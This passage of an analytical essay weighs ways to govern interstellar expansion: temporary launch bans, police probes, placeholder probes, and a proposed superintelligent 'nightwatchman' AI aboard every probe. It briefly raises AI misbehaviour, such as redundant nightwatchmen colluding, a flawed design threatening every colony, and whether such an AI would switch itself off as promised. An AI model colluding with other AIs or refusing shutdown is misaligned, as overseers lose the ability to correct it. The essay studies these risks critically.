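A ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of lapsing each year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and practically no chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, it would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 9,500. Arms control gives no reason to expect such stability. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

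A ban that protects collective reflection needs to last only until the reflection ends. If that took a century, the ban could have a fair chance of holding even if its chance of lapsing each year would doom a permanent one. *Introducing Plan A* similarly argues that because any AI deal is likely to break down eventually, people should use the time it gives them and finish within a few decades. Philosophers may not be able to finish that quickly, and a reflection of 10,000 years would need a ban far more durable than any treaty so far. Olson's argument is therefore weaker against people who want a pause than against those who want galaxies left untouched for ever.

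A lapse also does less harm if someone can still respond. Before technological maturity, the majority could overtake most of the first probes with faster ones. After maturity, its probes could still arrive almost as soon as the first ones. A hundredth of a full Dyson swarm could supply, in about ten days, the energy to send antimatter probes to every reachable galaxy. Stone allows about 20 years for a new arrival to build a small swarm, so police probes about ten days behind the replicators would find that they had barely started mining.

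Opponents of expansion might do almost as well by keeping police probes ready as by sending them. This depends on noticing a banned launch quickly, and they might not notice a small one in time. The majority would also have to build and maintain exactly the equipment that the ban forbids, under the command of somebody it trusts not to use it.

Olson's own remedy, police probes, is no more secure against lapses than a ban. The probes would have to keep working in billions of galaxies for as long as anyone might arrive, whereas a ban has to hold in one solar system. If each of 4.13 billion garrisons had a one-in-a-million chance of ever turning to some other purpose, about 4,100 would do so, each with an entire galaxy to itself. Most of these failures would stay local, so the remedy could still save the great majority of galaxies. But the police would have to occupy every galaxy to prevent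 others from occupying it, and whoever commanded them would have more power than any launcher they were meant to stop.

### Probes that hold a place open

Someone who fears a rival but has not decided what to do with the stars could send probes that occupy a place and leave it unused. The least restrictive version is a probe slow enough for a later one to overtake. If a group sends a probe to Andromeda at 0.5c, humanity has almost 2.5 million years to change its mind and still get there first with one travelling at 0.99c.

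If humanity can overtake a probe, a rival can too, so slow probes restrain only the people who send them. They could still be useful as an exception to a moratorium, for explorers or settlers who do not want to wait. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says that very slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose no threat, but that nobody yet knows how fast or capable a probe must be to pose one.

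To keep a rival out, a placeholder has to travel at close to the top speed and fortify its star system on arrival. It must then hand the system over when humanity sends word. Whoever holds the update key could therefore take control of the galaxy, which makes its theft or loss even more dangerous than it would be for a simple stop command. The designers must also decide what a placeholder should do if no message ever comes. Waiting forever would keep the galaxy empty, perhaps against the wishes of everyone alive, while opening it to anyone after a fixed period, such as a million years, would let rivals time their arrival.

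Such probes are not neutral, because the sender chooses the default and who holds the key. But they leave more choices open than machines with a fixed goal, and a majority that believed a rival launch was imminent might find no better option.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

The proposals so far try to prevent or postpone launches, whereas Forethought's nightwatchman is a condition for allowing them. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

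Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Messages between stars take years, so nobody at home could punish a crime in another star system in time, and the advantage of defence over attack would protect the criminal anyway. A single system could hurt all the others by racing to seize and burn resources, setting off one of the galactic disasters that Stone describes, or creating suffering on an enormous scale. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to work before the harm is done.

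Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, with a short universal code. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its new colony, or enough power to overcome any opposition there. To keep it, the nightwatchman might have to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that no new AI could interfere with it. It would stop probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it and obeyed the rules against racing. In all other matters, the settlers could govern themselves as they liked.

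Forethought also suggests some optional duties for nightwatchmen. If two people in different galaxies agree that each will use some resources for what the other values, a nightwatchman at each end could enforce the contract. Without this, one person could cheat for millions of years before the other found out. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, and they would accept changes to the code from "legitimate authorities", for example after a vote.

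Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With one nightwatchman at each of Sandberg's 10<sup>22</sup> stars, keeping the expected total to 0.01 would require each to have a lifetime failure rate of at most 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Backups and error correction can protect stored instructions that well, but they can't fix a mistake in the design, which every copy would share.

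Forethought acknowledges this danger. Because the nightwatchmen would hold decisive power everywhere, a bug common to all of them would threaten every colony at once. Using different designs would make a shared flaw less likely, but would also make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If ten independent designs each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten were flawed would be negligible, but the chance that at least one was would be almost 10 per cent. That trade is worthwhile if the danger is a tyrannical nightwatchman, since most colonies would escape, but not if it is vacuum decay, because a single colony that slipped past a faulty nightwatchman could destroy the rest.

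Designers might avoid part of this dilemma by putting three different nightwatchmen on each probe and letting any two overrule the third. If each had the same 1 per cent risk of being flawed, at least two would be flawed about 0.03 per cent of the time. That is still far above 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, and the three would have to share power for billions of years without fighting or colluding.

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal is "a lock-in event". A code that was too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress. If it were too narrow, rogues could evade it, and if it were too easy to change, they could rewrite it. Forethought wants people to settle the final version, if there is one, only after careful reflection. It argues that the alternatives, such as an AI that makes all the important decisions, would leave people with even less freedom, and that the nightwatchman "may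 be close to the minimum amount of lock-in necessary to avoid catastrophe".

A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its system, and some people would think this surveillance in itself made the future worse. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and expansion had separated the galaxies, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to others. Most of the people who will ever live might live after that. However, switching off would end the protection against suffering, and Ord estimates that each group of galaxies won't be isolated for about 150 billion years. Until then, everyone would have to trust the nightwatchman, the most powerful thing in their system, to switch itself off as promised.

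Forethought thinks the case for a nightwatchman depends mainly on whether anyone can guarantee that it will enforce the narrow code and nothing else. It would not trust any present government with such powers, and says it would probably oppose the idea if these guarantees proved impossible. This is the right condition, but meeting it requires writing a sound specification as well as proving that the software obeys it. A rule against "astronomical suffering", for example, needs a definition of suffering that covers minds nobody has yet imagined, and proving that the software follows the rule would not reveal a gap in that definition.

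Forethought says that a nightwatchman sent after a fast probe might not be able to catch or overpower what the probe had built, so the first dangerous probe must already carry one. But a group that launches without consent will leave the nightwatchman out. The nightwatchman can police the descendants of approved launches, but inspectors in the solar system would still have to stop unapproved ones.

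### Whose property it would protect

Forethought takes the idea from a passing remark in the Space Governance Plan, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the main scenario, which the project recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The project lists the supplement under speculative analysis. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the project kept the material out of the main text because it worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

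In the supplement, the nightwatchman is meant to protect property by preventing a colony from sending probes to seize resources that belong to others, so what it protects depends on who owns what. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario gives people claims to space that they can sell, so the rich of the 2030s could buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. The post compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners. It proposes banning such sales, whereas the supplement considers only a waiting period.

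The nightwatchman makes this dispute more serious. On Earth, people can change an unjust pattern of ownership through taxation, redistribution or revolution. An unchallengeable guardian of property would rule out revolution, and taxation and redistribution would depend on whoever could amend the code.

One answer is to distribute property in space gradually. The supplement considers distributing 10 per cent of resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. Its critic would assign space in shells 1,000 light-years thick. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, people would have allocated seven-tenths of the total after ten million years, and cosmic expansion would have removed only about 0.2 per cent of the galaxies by then. The last tenth would have to wait ten billion years, which is too long. Later generations could correct the mistakes of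 earlier rounds, but they would have to guard against cheating. A reader of the post pointed out that people might copy themselves to claim more shares.

*Carving up the future* argues more broadly for deciding little now. It cites the 1494 agreement in which Spain and Portugal divided lands they knew almost nothing about. It advises concentrating on procedures and on the outcomes that nearly everybody wants to rule out. A nightwatchman that enforced very few rules would fit that advice better than one that enforced property claims as they stood in 2040.

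### Who would enforce the enforcers

Inspection, police probes and nightwatchmen all need somebody with the authority to overrule everyone else. Hanson worries that a ban on interstellar colonisation would require strong central control for as long as it lasted. A colony at another star would escape that control, so the rulers would have their own reason to prohibit colonies, whatever they had first promised about reflection. On this view, a ban could suppress the variety and competition from which people learn, and the government enforcing it could become the longest-lasting in history.

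Defenders of a temporary ban can reply that it forbids very little. It would apply only to replicators leaving the solar system, so people could still settle Mars, mine asteroids, send ordinary probes to the stars and debate anything. Keeping the ban a century too long would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, while launching a century too early might be irreversible. The ban looks like the restriction that removes the fewest choices while keeping the larger ones open.

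The reply is convincing about what the ban forbids but less convincing about what enforcing it would require. How intrusive enforcement must be depends mostly on the replicator's weight. If a replicator weighs hundreds of tonnes and needs a huge launcher, inspectors can visit a few dozen sites and leave everybody else alone, and Hanson's fear looks exaggerated. If it weighs 30 grams and fits on a small rocket, they have to supervise every workshop that could make one, and even a narrow ban starts to need the kind of government he describes. Evidence from metallurgy suggests that the first replicators will be heavy, so a ban could begin with light inspection, but it would become more oppressive the longer it had to last.

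An expiry date would limit the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes clauses that require members to reauthorise such institutions, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964, when one American company held a majority of the shares, and replaced them with permanent ones that took effect in 1973. They were able to renegotiate because the other members had gained experience and bargaining power by then. Members of a moratorium might be unable to do the same if the inspectors had used the interim period to disarm them.

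Suppose a ban on launches expires every 25 years unless its members renew it, and each vote has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. The ban would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving the four votes needed to pass its first century, but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the 40 needed to last 1,000 years. Automatic renewal would improve those odds, but it would also remove the members' best protection against their own inspectors. A compromise would be to renew the ban automatically and let the inspectors' powers, budget and leadership lapse unless members voted to renew them. The ban would then survive a failed vote, though nobody would enforce it for a while.
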